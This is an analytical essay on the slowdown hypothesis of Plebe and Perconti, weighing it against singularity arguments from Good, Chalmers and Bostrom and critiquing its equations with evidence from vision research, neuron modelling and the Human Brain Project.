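# The slowdown hypothesis: whether the study of the brain and human-like AI would delay superintelligence

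## What the slowdown hypothesis claims and what it opposes

The slowdown hypothesis is the claim that progress towards human-like artificial intelligence (AI) slows as research succeeds, because each part of the mind that researchers manage to simulate reveals further parts that they must simulate too. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, of the Department of Cognitive Science in Messina, Italy, proposed it in 2012 in a chapter of the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. It opposes the singularity hypothesis, the claim that research speeds up as machines approach the human mind, and that AI which reaches human intelligence will soon go far beyond it by designing better AI.

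### The argument for a singularity

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the singularity argument the form that people still quote. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines, once they could think at all, would probably soon outstrip human powers. Good added a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

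Good wrote that to design the first ultraintelligent machine, people needed to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and he contributed a theory of how groups of neurons work together. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Machines would design the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles those would use. So in Good's view, human ignorance about the mind can delay progress only until the first ultraintelligent machine exists.

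The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took Good's paragraph apart into premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
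2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Hard research problems don't count as defeaters, so anyone who thinks the problems are too hard has to deny one of the premises. Chalmers lets "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" mean within decades. In 2010, he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he gave it better than even odds before 2100.

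The third premise contains the assumption that Chalmers calls the most crucial. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers. Chalmers assumes that it is then better at design in at least the same proportion, so the system it builds is another 10% more intelligent, and so on. At that rate, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. But the gains might instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and the total gain would then never get much past 21%. Chalmers defends the proportional assumption, but grants that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind.

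### What Plebe and Perconti hold

Plebe and Perconti accept more of this than the title of their chapter suggests. They think progress in neuroscience leaves open the possibility of designing intelligent machines, and they find none of the philosophical objections really compelling. The best-known objections came from Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no computing machine could emulate human thought, and John Searle, who argued that a machine might reproduce a person's behaviour without having a mind. Chalmers also rejects both. Plebe and Perconti accept that a singularity, if it came, would be a turning point in human history.

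They doubt only that achieving human-like systems would bring a singularity with it. They see the opposite trend in the recent history of neuroscience and AI. They count an important success in simulating some aspect of human behaviour as progress, but also as a point of slowdown, because it shows how complex the overall function is. The simulated part turns out to be just one of the many mental processes that an artificial mind would need. One of their examples is the discovery in 1959 of cells in the brain's primary visual area that respond to lines at particular angles. The discovery made people confident that artificial vision comparable to human vision was on its way. Neuroscientists now regard what that area does as a small part of seeing, and the simplest part.

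They acknowledge that there is no knockdown argument that the slowdown is intrinsic to building intelligent systems, only good empirical evidence so far. Their equations likewise show only how a field could slow down under certain conditions. The hypothesis is therefore unusually vulnerable to newer evidence, since it rests on a historical record that stopped in 2012. They have since revised their view.

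Plebe and Perconti name two causes of the slowdown. One comes from the logic of scientific discovery, in which research on one component often uncovers another that needs its own research. They call this spawning. Sometimes a process that looked like a single unit turns out to be two nearly independent ones, or researchers looking for a known process find an unknown one. Sometimes a known process that nobody could reproduce artificially, for lack of evidence, becomes clearer and opens a new line of work.

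The other cause is a change in what people expect of "intelligence". Early AI researchers worked with a thin, idealised notion, roughly a mind without a body that processes information by formal rules. Research based on that notion progressed well, and calculating machines overtook human calculators long ago. Researchers have since come to think that a human-like mind must have emotion, bodily skill, moral reasoning and social understanding.

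These causes have different consequences for the singularity. Branching means that a fixed goal was further away than it looked. The widening idea of intelligence has moved the goal itself, so a machine could fall further short of it without getting worse at anything, and even while getting steadily better at designing AI.

### Human-like AI, human-level AI and superintelligence

The slowdown hypothesis is about human-like AI, meaning AI that reproduces the range of human mental abilities and, in the stronger sense of the term, does so by working as the brain does. Human-level AI, by contrast, is AI that performs as well as people on a stated range of tasks, however it works inside. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was at least human-level at chess but not human-like. It could do nothing else, and, unlike any grandmaster, it chose its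 moves by searching about 200 million positions a second.

Plebe and Perconti do not count Deep Blue as a step towards general intelligence, partly because it was so specialised. They also object that its designers, in pursuit of performance, had given up on making it work like a brain, so no advance in neuroscience could feed into it. Working like a brain is the stronger sense of "human-like". Yet in their formal treatment they measure the remaining distance by performance alone, and by that measure it should not matter how a system gets its results. The chapter therefore contains two claims. The first, that copying the brain looks harder the more one learns about it, is fairly plausible. The second, that matching human performance gets harder too, is much bolder, and evidence about the brain supports it only if matching that performance requires copying the brain.

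Chalmers's argument needs no such likeness. It measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so a system with the right outputs qualifies whatever goes on inside it. Bostrom (1998) is just as permissive in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. But the fields he lists include general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that was brilliant at designing algorithms and hopeless with people would not qualify. The widening of "intelligence" is therefore somewhat relevant.

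Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book about the subject, reports that he later sorted takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one might take only minutes. Chalmers's "soon after" allows decades, so it would cover even some slow takeoffs, and one can accept his argument without expecting a sudden one.

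### How long, by what route, and how fast afterwards

The debate often merges three questions that are easy to separate: how long human-like AI will take, whether it has to come before superintelligence, and how fast progress will be afterwards. In 1998 Bostrom discussed the difficulty of learning how brains work and the speed of progress after human-level AI as separate topics, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) distinguishes timelines from takeoff speeds. The history that Plebe and Perconti collected bears most directly on the first question. Even if they are right about that and human-like AI takes two hundred years, the other two questions remain open.

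Superintelligence might still arrive sooner by another route. Chalmers points out that the chain of machines designing machines need not, in principle, start at the human level. It could start with a system far less intelligent than people overall, if that system could improve itself or design better successors, although he thinks it is not obvious that there will be such systems. The ability that has to grow could be as narrow as programming. A system that programs well enough might later build other abilities, such as social skill, into a successor without having them itself.

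Plebe and Perconti noted that designing algorithms is a special ability that few humans have, and that someone might hope to escape the slowdown by building only that ability and not the rest of the mind. They answered that no artificial system had yet shown any sign of this ability. That was a reasonable reply in 2012, but it concerned only the technology of the time and didn't address whether a system with this ability would also need the rest of a mind.

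The latest major restatement of the singularity argument, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), takes this route. The argument requires AI that can do AI research, not a human-like mind. Better AI would do more and better research, which would yield better AI, in a feedback loop. The group of 22, which includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks AI may well take over this work before most other work, since it is mainly digital and often has clear measures of success. They judge that the gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, so this remains an argument about what could happen. But if the threshold is where they put it, slow progress on brain-like machines would not keep anyone from crossing it.

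If there is no such detour and superintelligence does have to pass through human-like AI, then the two hundred years delay superintelligence as well, but they don't determine how fast progress is afterwards. Until the first human-like machine exists, people do all the research. After that, machines can join in, and they may be faster or far more numerous. Progress would stay as slow only if branching held up the machines about as badly as it held up people, which it might. Plebe and Perconti allow their standard of performance to lie above that of the average human, so they evidently don't expect the difficulty to end at human level. But this needs a separate argument, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied to their chapter in the same volume, expected the opposite once AI designs AI. Chalmers's time frames allow for a long wait followed by faster progress, with up to centuries before human-level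 AI and then decades at most for each step beyond it.

An early arrival does not guarantee a rapid takeoff either. Chalmers's example is whole brain emulation, running a mind on a computer by copying a particular brain's structure and activity in detail. Past a certain point, improving an emulation makes it more faithful to the original brain, but no more intelligent than the person it copies. Success would therefore not by itself show anyone how to build something more intelligent, although emulations on faster hardware might help search for another method. More generally, AI that works on AI can have different results. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) includes under recursive self-improvement cases in which the intelligence of successive systems explodes, cases in which progress only becomes some multiple faster, and cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. Any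 of these could happen whether the wait is short or long.

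## The mathematical model of the slowdown

Plebe and Perconti's equations describe a field in which researchers make steady progress on every part of a problem they know about, yet the remaining distance keeps growing. *The slowdown hypothesis* (Plebe and Perconti, 2011), an extended abstract, presented the argument without equations, using cases from the history of neuroscience and AI. Plebe and Perconti added the mathematics in the 2012 chapter, where they write that they noticed the pattern in the history of science before they tried to formalise it. The model therefore restates their suspicion and adds no evidence for it. To formalise it, they had to choose how to measure the distance to a human-like mind and how quickly branching multiplies the work, and the results depend heavily on both choices.

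### The shortfall

Equation 17.1 defines the shortfall, D, as the summed distance between an artificial system's performance and the reference performance. Each component p belongs to a set P, and the system's performance on it, p̂, lies between 0 (no ability at all) and 1 (the reference performance). Then:

D = Σ (1 − p̂), summed over every component in P

Suppose a system scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 on three components. Its shortfall, D, is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.4. If researchers discover a fourth component, on which the system scores 0, D rises to 2.4, although the system has not changed. Much of what is surprising in the model's results comes from the fact that a discovery can raise D in this way.

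Plebe and Perconti anticipate the objection that D can at best approach 0, whereas the singularity hypothesis is about machines that surpass human intelligence. They reply that the reference may lie above the average human, but this only partly answers the objection. No score can exceed the reference, wherever it lies, so a system that calculates a million times faster than the reference scores no higher than one that just matches it. A surplus in one component also cannot make up for a gap in another. D is therefore a reasonable measure of how human-like a system is across all components, but a poor measure of how much it can do.

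### How branching enters

Plebe and Perconti assume that performance on every component improves continuously as research accumulates, so no component is insoluble. They call this a "leap of faith in progress". They also give every component the same learning curve, which they admit is a very crude simplification. After t years of research on a component, its remaining shortfall is e^(−t/a).

The quantity *a* is the improvement time. Plebe and Perconti call it a rate, but a larger value means slower improvement. After *a* years, about 37% of a component's original shortfall remains. The shortfall halves about every 17 years when *a* = 25 and about every 7 years when *a* = 10.

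Branching needs two more quantities. The branching interval, T, is the research time after which a component may give rise to another one, and the branching fraction, φ, is the share of components that actually do so. A new component starts with no performance at all and then improves along the same curve as the others. With tᵢ for the date at which component number i appears, equation 17.2 amounts to:

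D(t) = Σ e^(−(t − tᵢ)/a), summed over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to (2φ)^(t/T)

Plebe and Perconti count only completed intervals in t/T and round the number of components up to a whole number. Their model has all components branch at the same moment. They acknowledge that real components would not, but say this would only make the curve less regular, and that the long-run trend would be similar as long as T is the average interval.

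Two plotted examples cover a hundred years. The first has a = 25, T = 5 and φ = 0.6. In the second, researchers master each component faster and branching happens less often but more widely, with a = 10, T = 8 and φ = 0.7. In both, D rises away from 0.

The upper limit of the sum doesn't quite match the verbal description. If a fraction φ of the components each give rise to one new component, and the old ones stay, the total should grow by a factor of 1 + φ in each interval, but in the equation it grows by a factor of 2φ. The same mismatch arises if branching means that one component turns out to be two, because the components that don't split still count. A factor of 2φ makes sense only if every component that fails to branch is removed from the total.

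With φ = 0.6, the equation multiplies the number of components by 1.2 every five years, which yields about 38 after a century. The verbal description would multiply it by 1.6, which yields about 12,000. In the equation, the total grows only if more than half of the components branch, because 2φ equals 1 when exactly half do. Under the verbal description, any branching makes the total grow.

This looks like a slip in the formula, but it doesn't undermine the argument. If a fifth of the components branch in each interval, the verbal description gives a growth factor of 1.2, so one can keep the curves and read φ differently. If anything, the printed equation understates the slowdown described in the paper.

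### A worked example

The following version is simpler than equation 17.2. Neither it nor the arithmetic based on it comes from the chapter.

Let g be the factor by which the number of components grows in each interval, so that g = 2φ. Let q = e^(−T/a), which is the share of a component's shortfall that survives one interval of research. The field starts with one component and a shortfall of 1. In each interval, research cuts the existing shortfall to q times its previous size, and branching then adds new components with a shortfall of 1 each. After n intervals there are gⁿ components, and the shortfall is:

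D = qⁿ + (g − 1)(gⁿ − qⁿ)/(g − q)

The first term, qⁿ, is what remains of the original component's shortfall. The second is the shortfall of everything that branching has added since.

With a = 25, T = 5 and φ = 0.6, g is 1.2 and q is about 0.82. In the first five years research removes 0.18 from the shortfall and branching adds 0.20, so D rises only from 1 to 1.02. (A fifth of a component makes sense only as an average over many fields.) After that, branching outpaces research. D reaches about 3.3 after 50 years and about 20 after 100, when the problem looks twenty times as big as it did at the start. Without branching, D would be 0.02 by then and the problem would be nearly solved.

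Plebe and Perconti's own rounding gives about 18 at year 100, because by then it dates most components up to one interval too early, which gives them a head start. Rounding matters more in their other example, where D after 96 years is about 24 in the simplified version and about 12 with rounding, but the direction is the same in every case.

In this model, faster research cannot stop D from growing. Even if researchers fully mastered every component within a single interval, so that q = 0, there would still be a shortfall from the components that had just appeared. In the first example there are about 32 components at year 95 and 38 at year 100, so D would still be about 6.4 and growing by 20% every five years. More generally, D grows without limit for every g above 1. The speed of research affects what share of the known components remains unsolved, but that share settles at a fixed level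 while the number of components keeps multiplying.

So the result depends almost entirely on g. Plebe and Perconti describe the first example as one in which a new process comes along about every five years. Taken literally, that would mean 20 new components in a century. D would then level off at about 5.5, while an ever larger share of the known components approached the reference performance. In the equation, however, the components multiply because each newly discovered one branches as readily as the original did, so one interval near the end of the century adds more than six new components.

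That is a strong assumption. It may hold for a young field whose first components were large and vague, such as "vision" or "language". It seems less likely for the narrow components found later, since a process that researchers have already split several times presumably has fewer parts left to find. Plebe and Perconti partly concede this in a later version of the model.

### Known components and all components

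D measures the shortfall only for the components researchers know about, so it can be smaller at the beginning of research than after a century of it. Plebe and Perconti acknowledge that this may seem paradoxical, but explain that D is relative to the set of processes under study and is "not an absolute measure".

Equation 17.3 shows what an absolute measure would look like. It uses the set P̃ of all the components that a generally intelligent system needs, including those that nobody has discovered. Performance on an undiscovered component is 0, so each one adds a full 1 to the shortfall:

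absolute shortfall = (number of all components − number of known components) + D

I. J. Good's machine would have to close the absolute shortfall, or at least the part that matters for designing machines. The relative shortfall, D, is the part of the absolute shortfall that researchers can see.

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a mind needs 100 components. At the start, researchers know of one component and have made no progress on it, so the absolute shortfall is 100. The table shows the simplified model after 100 years, with a = 25 and T = 5 throughout.

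| Growth factor per interval (g) | Known components | Relative shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no branching) | 1 | 0.02 | 99 |
| 1.1 | 7 | 2.4 | 96 |
| 1.2 | 38 | 20 | 82 |

By the relative measure, the field without branching has almost finished and the field with the most branching has made the least progress. The absolute measure reverses this order. The field with the most branching has covered 18 of the 100 points because its researchers found 38 components to work on, while researchers in the field without branching have perfected one component and haven't discovered the other 99. Discovering what a mind contains helps researchers build one and never sets them back.

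In the middle row, where g = 1.1, the relative shortfall falls to about 0.8 after twenty to twenty-five years, then climbs to 2.4. Researchers in such a field would have a promising first generation, followed by several decades in which the goal seemed to recede. Plebe and Perconti report roughly this experience in AI, and the model explains it quite well. But the absolute shortfall would be falling throughout those decades.

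The absolute shortfall would also fall faster and faster. With g = 1.2, the field covers about 3 of the 100 points in its first 50 years and about 15 in the next 50. Researchers run out of new components to discover some time after year 125, and by year 200 the absolute shortfall is below 3. The relative shortfall peaks at around 50 points, when discovery is nearly complete, and then shrinks too, because by then the two measures are the same. Equation 17.2 has no such peak because it lets the list of components grow forever, whereas equation 17.3 treats the complete list as a definite number. The two equations are therefore compatible only until every component has been discovered.

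If the list is finite, the same branching that makes D grow also makes progress in the modeled field accelerate for more than a century, which is close to the opposite of a slowdown. I think this is the most serious problem with using the model to support the hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about progress and D mostly measures how much work researchers have discovered.

Plebe and Perconti have a practical reason for using the relative measure. Nobody can know the full set P̃ in advance, because knowing every process that contributes to general intelligence would mean knowing almost everything about intelligence. In practice, they write, researchers discover that some component is important and almost immediately begin trying to simulate it. Their example is consciousness, where philosophers' attention set off a growing amount of research on machine consciousness. This is a good reason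 not to put a number on the absolute shortfall, but it doesn't justify treating a rise in the relative shortfall as a loss of ground.

A reader raised a related objection in a comment under Plebe and Perconti's posted abstract. The reader argued that if intelligence requires consciousness, whoever builds an intelligent machine will have built a conscious one, and if it doesn't, nobody needs to build a conscious one. Either way, the discovery can't make intelligent machines harder to build. The objection is right about the absolute shortfall. But a research group that had planned without considering consciousness would still find that it had more work to do than it thought, and would have to push back its forecasts.

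The relative shortfall is therefore more useful for explaining forecasts than for measuring progress. If researchers estimate the time remaining from the components they can see, and the number they can see keeps growing, they will repeatedly push back their estimates even if nothing has gone wrong in the research and it is not slowing down.

D is a sum over a growing set of components, so it has no fixed ceiling, although Plebe and Perconti introduce it as a normalised distance. Dividing D by the number of known components gives the average shortfall, which does have a fixed ceiling. In the first example, this average falls from 1 at the start to about 0.52 after a century, so the typical known component improves a good deal even as D rises twentyfold. A machine that was perfect on 37 components and failed completely on one would have a D of exactly 1, the same as the field had at the start.

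### When later components matter less

Plebe and Perconti consider two reasons why equation 17.2 might be too pessimistic. Researchers may study the more important components first, so that later discoveries matter less and less to intelligent behaviour. Branching may also eventually slow. They say that, to be fair, they add only terms that warrant more optimism.

Equation 17.4 lets the branching fraction decline over time:

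φ(t) = φ∞ + (1 − φ∞)e^(−t/γ)

At the start φ is 1, so every component branches. It then falls towards a permanent level, φ∞, and γ sets how long the fall takes. Equation 17.5 uses this changing fraction to count the components, and it also gives component number i a weight of i^(−β), where β is the decay in importance:

D(t) = Σ i^(−β) e^(−(t − tᵢ)/a)

With β = 0, every component counts equally, as before. With β = 0.9, the tenth component counts about 13% as much as the first, and the hundredth less than 2% as much.

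The chapter again gives two examples, both with φ∞ = 0.7. The one with a = 25 and T = 5 has β = 0.9 and γ = 10, so most of the decline in branching happens within thirty years. The one with a = 10 and T = 8 has β = 0.8 and γ = 100, and φ is still about 0.81 after a century. Plebe and Perconti report that D no longer gets worse and stays around 1 for the hundred years, but that branching still keeps it from falling towards 0.

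This result looks robust, since the slowdown remains after two concessions. But the long-run outcome depends on whether β is above or below 1. In each interval the number of components grows by a factor of g. The new components have higher numbers than the old ones, so each counts for only about g^(−β) times as much. A new generation therefore counts for about g^(1−β) times as much as the one before it. If β is below 1, that factor is greater than 1, so every generation adds more to the shortfall than the last, and D eventually grows without limit, as in equation 17.2. If β is above 1, every generation adds less than the last, and D falls towards 0 even though branching never stops. If β is exactly 1, D levels off.

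Plebe and Perconti chose 0.9 and 0.8. With β = 0.9 and a long-run growth factor of 1.4, each generation counts for only 3.4% more than the one before it, so D takes about a century to double. This growth is hardly visible on a graph that covers a hundred years. With their rounding, the equation gives about 2.5 at year 100 for this example, above the value of 1 that they describe, and the curve is still rising.

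If β is 1.1 instead of 0.9 and everything else stays the same, D at year 100 is about 0.9, which is not dramatically different from its value with β = 0.9. After a thousand years, D is about 0.002 with β = 1.1 and about 1,100 with β = 0.9. A thousand-year extrapolation of this model shouldn't be taken seriously as a forecast, but it shows that a small change in β reverses the qualitative conclusion. It is hard to imagine a measurement precise enough to settle the value of β, because it would have to determine whether the hundredth component of the mind is 1.6% as important as the first or only 0.6%.

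When β is above 1, the weights of the components add up to a finite total, however many there are, so researchers eventually find nearly everything that matters. When β is 1 or less, the weights have no finite total, so what researchers haven't discovered always outweighs what they have. Someone who believes the mind is like this will find the slowdown hypothesis natural, but someone who doesn't will have no reason to pick a β of 0.9.

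Plebe and Perconti also concede little about branching. They mention the objection that branching will not continue forever and at the same rate, but their equation allows only for a lower rate. With φ∞ = 0.7, the number of components still grows by 40% per interval in the long run, which is more than the 20% in their original example with a = 25. If φ∞ were 0.5 or less, the growth would stop and D would fall to 0 whatever the value of β. They present their values as examples and do not estimate them from data, not even from the vision research they later offer as evidence.

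### What the equations leave out

Plebe and Perconti acknowledge other simplifications in the model, and they think that correcting most of them would make the predicted progress even slower. The main simplification is that the model treats components as independent. A new component needs an interface with at least the component it came from, and often with several others. They suggest that understanding how processes interact is often harder than simulating the processes themselves.

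If that's right, the effect could be large. Thirty-eight components form 703 possible pairs, and doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs presumably don't interact significantly, though the number that do is unknown. The objection about known and unknown components also only partly applies to interactions. They are part of the absolute shortfall too, and they would make the last stage, when most components exist and someone has to fit them together, harder than the equations imply.

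Other complications are dead ends and discoveries that help many fields at once. The chapter's example of a dead end is the "2½-dimensional sketch", a proposed intermediate stage of vision between the flat image and the solid object. A dead end wastes effort, but it also means that a supposed component was never needed and should come off the list. Plebe and Perconti's main example of a discovery that helps many fields is connectionism, which models mental processes with networks of simple connected units. They add that such a success may end older lines of research, as new ones based on it replace them.

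The simplified example gives a rough sense of how much a discovery of this kind would have to achieve. In it, D is about 20 after 100 years. A breakthrough that halved the shortfall on every known component would bring D down to 10, but D would be back at about 16 five years later and above 20 within ten, because new components would keep arriving as fast as before. So occasional breakthroughs aren't enough, and even a regular series of them couldn't keep D level for good, since more new components would arrive after each one than after the last. But a method that handled many components together would lower g, the quantity that decides the outcome, because those components would no longer need research of their own.

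Plebe and Perconti conclude that interactions of all these kinds would probably make the slowdown worse. I don't see how that follows from their list. Interfaces between components add work, but shared breakthroughs and abandoned research programmes remove some, and they don't show in the chapter which effect is larger.

The model assumes that every component improves at the same pace however many there are, which favors AI research in a way that Plebe and Perconti don't discuss. If progress takes effort, the total effort has to grow in proportion to the number of components, about 38-fold over the century in the first example. Suppose instead that a fixed number of researchers divide their time equally among the components, and that progress on each is proportional to the time spent on it. The whole field could then gain at most 1/a per year, or 4 points in a century, against the 18 in the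 table. This would be a real slowdown compared with the accelerating progress of the original version, and it would appear in the absolute shortfall as well as the relative one. Plebe and Perconti come close to this idea when they doubt that computational and design capacities can grow indefinitely even at a linear rate, let alone exponentially. I think a model that limited total effort would have served them better than the one they published.

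The model also doesn't specify who does the research. It keeps the improvement time and the branching interval constant for the whole century, as they might be if people did all the work. This leaves out the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, that the case for a rapid takeoff depends on. Within those limits, the equations show that the list of unfinished work can grow even while researchers make steady progress on every known component. Concluding that the slowdown would last also requires assuming that the list has no end in sight and that its later entries matter nearly as much as the early ones. Both assumptions are claims about the mind that equations can't establish.

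## What brain research shows about the pace of understanding

Plebe and Perconti took much of their evidence from neuroscience, especially the study of vision. Research on artificial vision is almost as old as AI, and neuroscientists understand vision better than any other brain function. If components multiply as people study them, the history of vision research should show it.

### How vision research branched

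A diagram in the 2012 chapter divides artificial vision into 13 research fields and cites one work as the start of each. The earliest is a 1973 model of how cells in V1, the brain's primary visual area, respond to lines at particular angles. A 1976 model describes how V1 divides its input between the two eyes. Later fields include colour constancy (1991), motion (1992), attention (2001) and faces (2006).

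Plebe and Perconti chose the branches themselves. They included only simulations of visual abilities that neuroscientists had clearly identified, and only those that followed what was known about the matching brain process. They write that the list is neither exhaustive nor objective, and that choosing where a field begins is largely subjective. Plebe wrote or co-wrote two of the 13 works.

Two of the listed fields begin in the 1970s, none in the 1980s, five in the 1990s and six between 2001 and 2007. From 1976 to 2007 the count grows by about 35% every five years, faster than in either of the chapter's first two plotted examples. But from 1991 on, new fields begin at a fairly even rate of about two every three years. Thirteen hand-picked entries aren't enough to show whether the list grows exponentially or by steady additions. If the additions are steady, the shortfall in the slowdown model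 levels off.

The dates in the diagram are also those of the models, and the discoveries came earlier. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported the angle-sensitive cells of V1 in 1959, 14 years before the model in the diagram. Neuroscientists named the brain's face area in 1997, nine years before its model. So some of the branching comes from modellers catching up with earlier discoveries.

V1 itself provides better evidence. Hubel and Wiesel had recorded from single cells in anaesthetised cats while showing the cats spots and bars of light. Their results suggested that V1 breaks an image into edges, which later areas assemble into objects. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that neuroscientists understood perhaps 10% to 20% of how V1 works under normal conditions. They reached this figure by combining the share of cells that experimenters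 sample with the share of those cells' responses that standard models of this kind explain.

They gave several reasons for the low figure. Electrodes pick up large, active cells more easily than quiet ones. Experimenters had mostly used bars and gratings, which suit the standard models, and seldom natural scenes. A cell's response also depends on the rest of the image and on what its neighbours are doing.

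The estimate is rough and more than twenty years old, but it undercuts the optimism of 1959, since V1 was the most thoroughly studied area of the best-understood brain function. It doesn't show that research was slowing down, because there is no similar estimate from 1975 or 1990 to compare it with.

Branching of this kind still happens. A Chinese newspaper report, *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (刘, 2026), describes a new map of the mouse motor cortex, the region that plans and controls voluntary movement. Most earlier maps divided this region into two areas. Researchers from Basel and the Allen Institute in the United States analysed 547 experiments that traced where each small part sends its signals, and they found 16 subregions. They found the same 16 when they traced single neurons and when they examined cell types.

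Going from two parts to sixteen is an eightfold increase and a clear case of branching. But the researchers also found that these subregions communicate with the rest of the cortex according to the same wiring logic, so the sixteen may need far less than eight times as much explanation as the two did.

### A neuron model without an equal

Plebe and Perconti also point to what they consider the greatest success in the mathematical modelling of the brain. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how a nerve cell fires. They worked on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is thick enough to take an electrode inside. In its basic form, the model is:

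C dV/dt = I − G₁m³h(V − E₁) − G₂n⁴(V − E₂) − G₃(V − E₃)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current an experimenter injects. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak. Each G is its current's maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels in the membrane are open. Each has its own equation for how it changes with voltage and time.

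Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these equations to fibres whose voltage they controlled, then calculated what would happen in a fibre whose voltage could change freely. The calculated impulse had about the right shape and travelled at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2. They had derived a fact about the whole fibre from measurements of its parts, without building that fact into the equations, which is a good standard for explaining something in the brain.

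Writing sixty years later, Plebe and Perconti said that nobody had since developed a mathematical model of similar importance for the brain. In their view, models of synaptic transmission and nerve fibre growth were missing, oversimplified or limited.

"Similar importance" is hard to measure, but at least two findings are decent candidates. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that certain dopamine cells signal the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets, a quantity that computer scientists already used to train machines. In the same decade, theorists proposed that an animal tracks its heading with a ring of neurons, and that a single patch of activity moves around the ring as the animal turns. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman observed such a patch in the fruit fly's brain in 2015.

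Neither result applies as widely as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, versions of which describe most cells that fire impulses. But both explain what a group of cells computes, which Hodgkin and Huxley did not try to explain. The record since 1952 therefore looks more like a few scattered successes at a harder task than a long decline.

### The complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which *MIT Technology Review* published in October 2011. They were responding to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity by 2045. They argued that AI able to cause a singularity would need software based on a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that this understanding gets harder to extend as it grows, which they called the complexity brake.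 In extracts reproduced by *Existential risk from AI*, a website that maps such arguments, they say that researchers need ever more specialised knowledge and have to keep expanding their theories in ever more complex ways.

The complexity brake differs slightly from branching. Plebe and Perconti are mainly concerned with the number of components, while Allen and Greaves also expect each further step of understanding to take more effort. Their reason, in the passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, is that millions of years of evolution have shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors. If every circuit is specialized in this way, understanding one helps little in understanding the next.

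Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design can't be that complicated, because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that about half of that concerns the brain, equivalent to roughly a million lines of code. A brain in which every circuit had its own design would need trillions of bytes.

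In an earlier essay, Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil estimated that an adult brain's connections alone contain a million times more information than the genome. He explained that the genome specifies processes that begin with a good deal of randomness and then organise themselves. He also stressed how repetitive the brain's structure is. Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) quotes his example of the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement, where by his count a module of four types of neuron occurs about ten billion times.

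The biologist P. Z. Myers, who wrote that blog post, answered that repetition doesn't fix the argument. He said that knowing how the processor works is necessary for reverse-engineering the whole, but not sufficient.

Kurzweil's figure counts against endless branching. A genome of limited size can specify only a limited number of inherited designs, so the list of components presumably has an end, and later entries should often be variants of earlier ones. The shared wiring logic in the mouse motor cortex is consistent with this. But short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The genome doesn't describe what an adult brain computes. To work that out from the genome, researchers would have to simulate how a brain develops and learns, which nobody can do. Kurzweil's figure is therefore a good reply to the claim that every circuit is unique, but a much weaker reply to the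 claim that understanding will come slowly.

The two sides also had no common measure of progress. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) makes this criticism of Allen in particular. Qualitative claims that progress is slow and that there is a long way to go aren't enough alone to tell whether brain science will reach a given point by 2045.

### The Human Brain Project

The largest attempt to speed up brain research was the Human Brain Project, which the European Union adopted as a flagship in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind the project, had said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. The project ran until 2023 and cost about €607 million.

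Markram and his colleagues used an early version of the method in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015). They simulated about 0.3 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses (the junctions through which neurons pass signals). They had measured only a small part of the wiring and used statistical rules to fill in the rest. The simulation reproduced several patterns of activity known from experiments, but it didn't see, learn or control anything.

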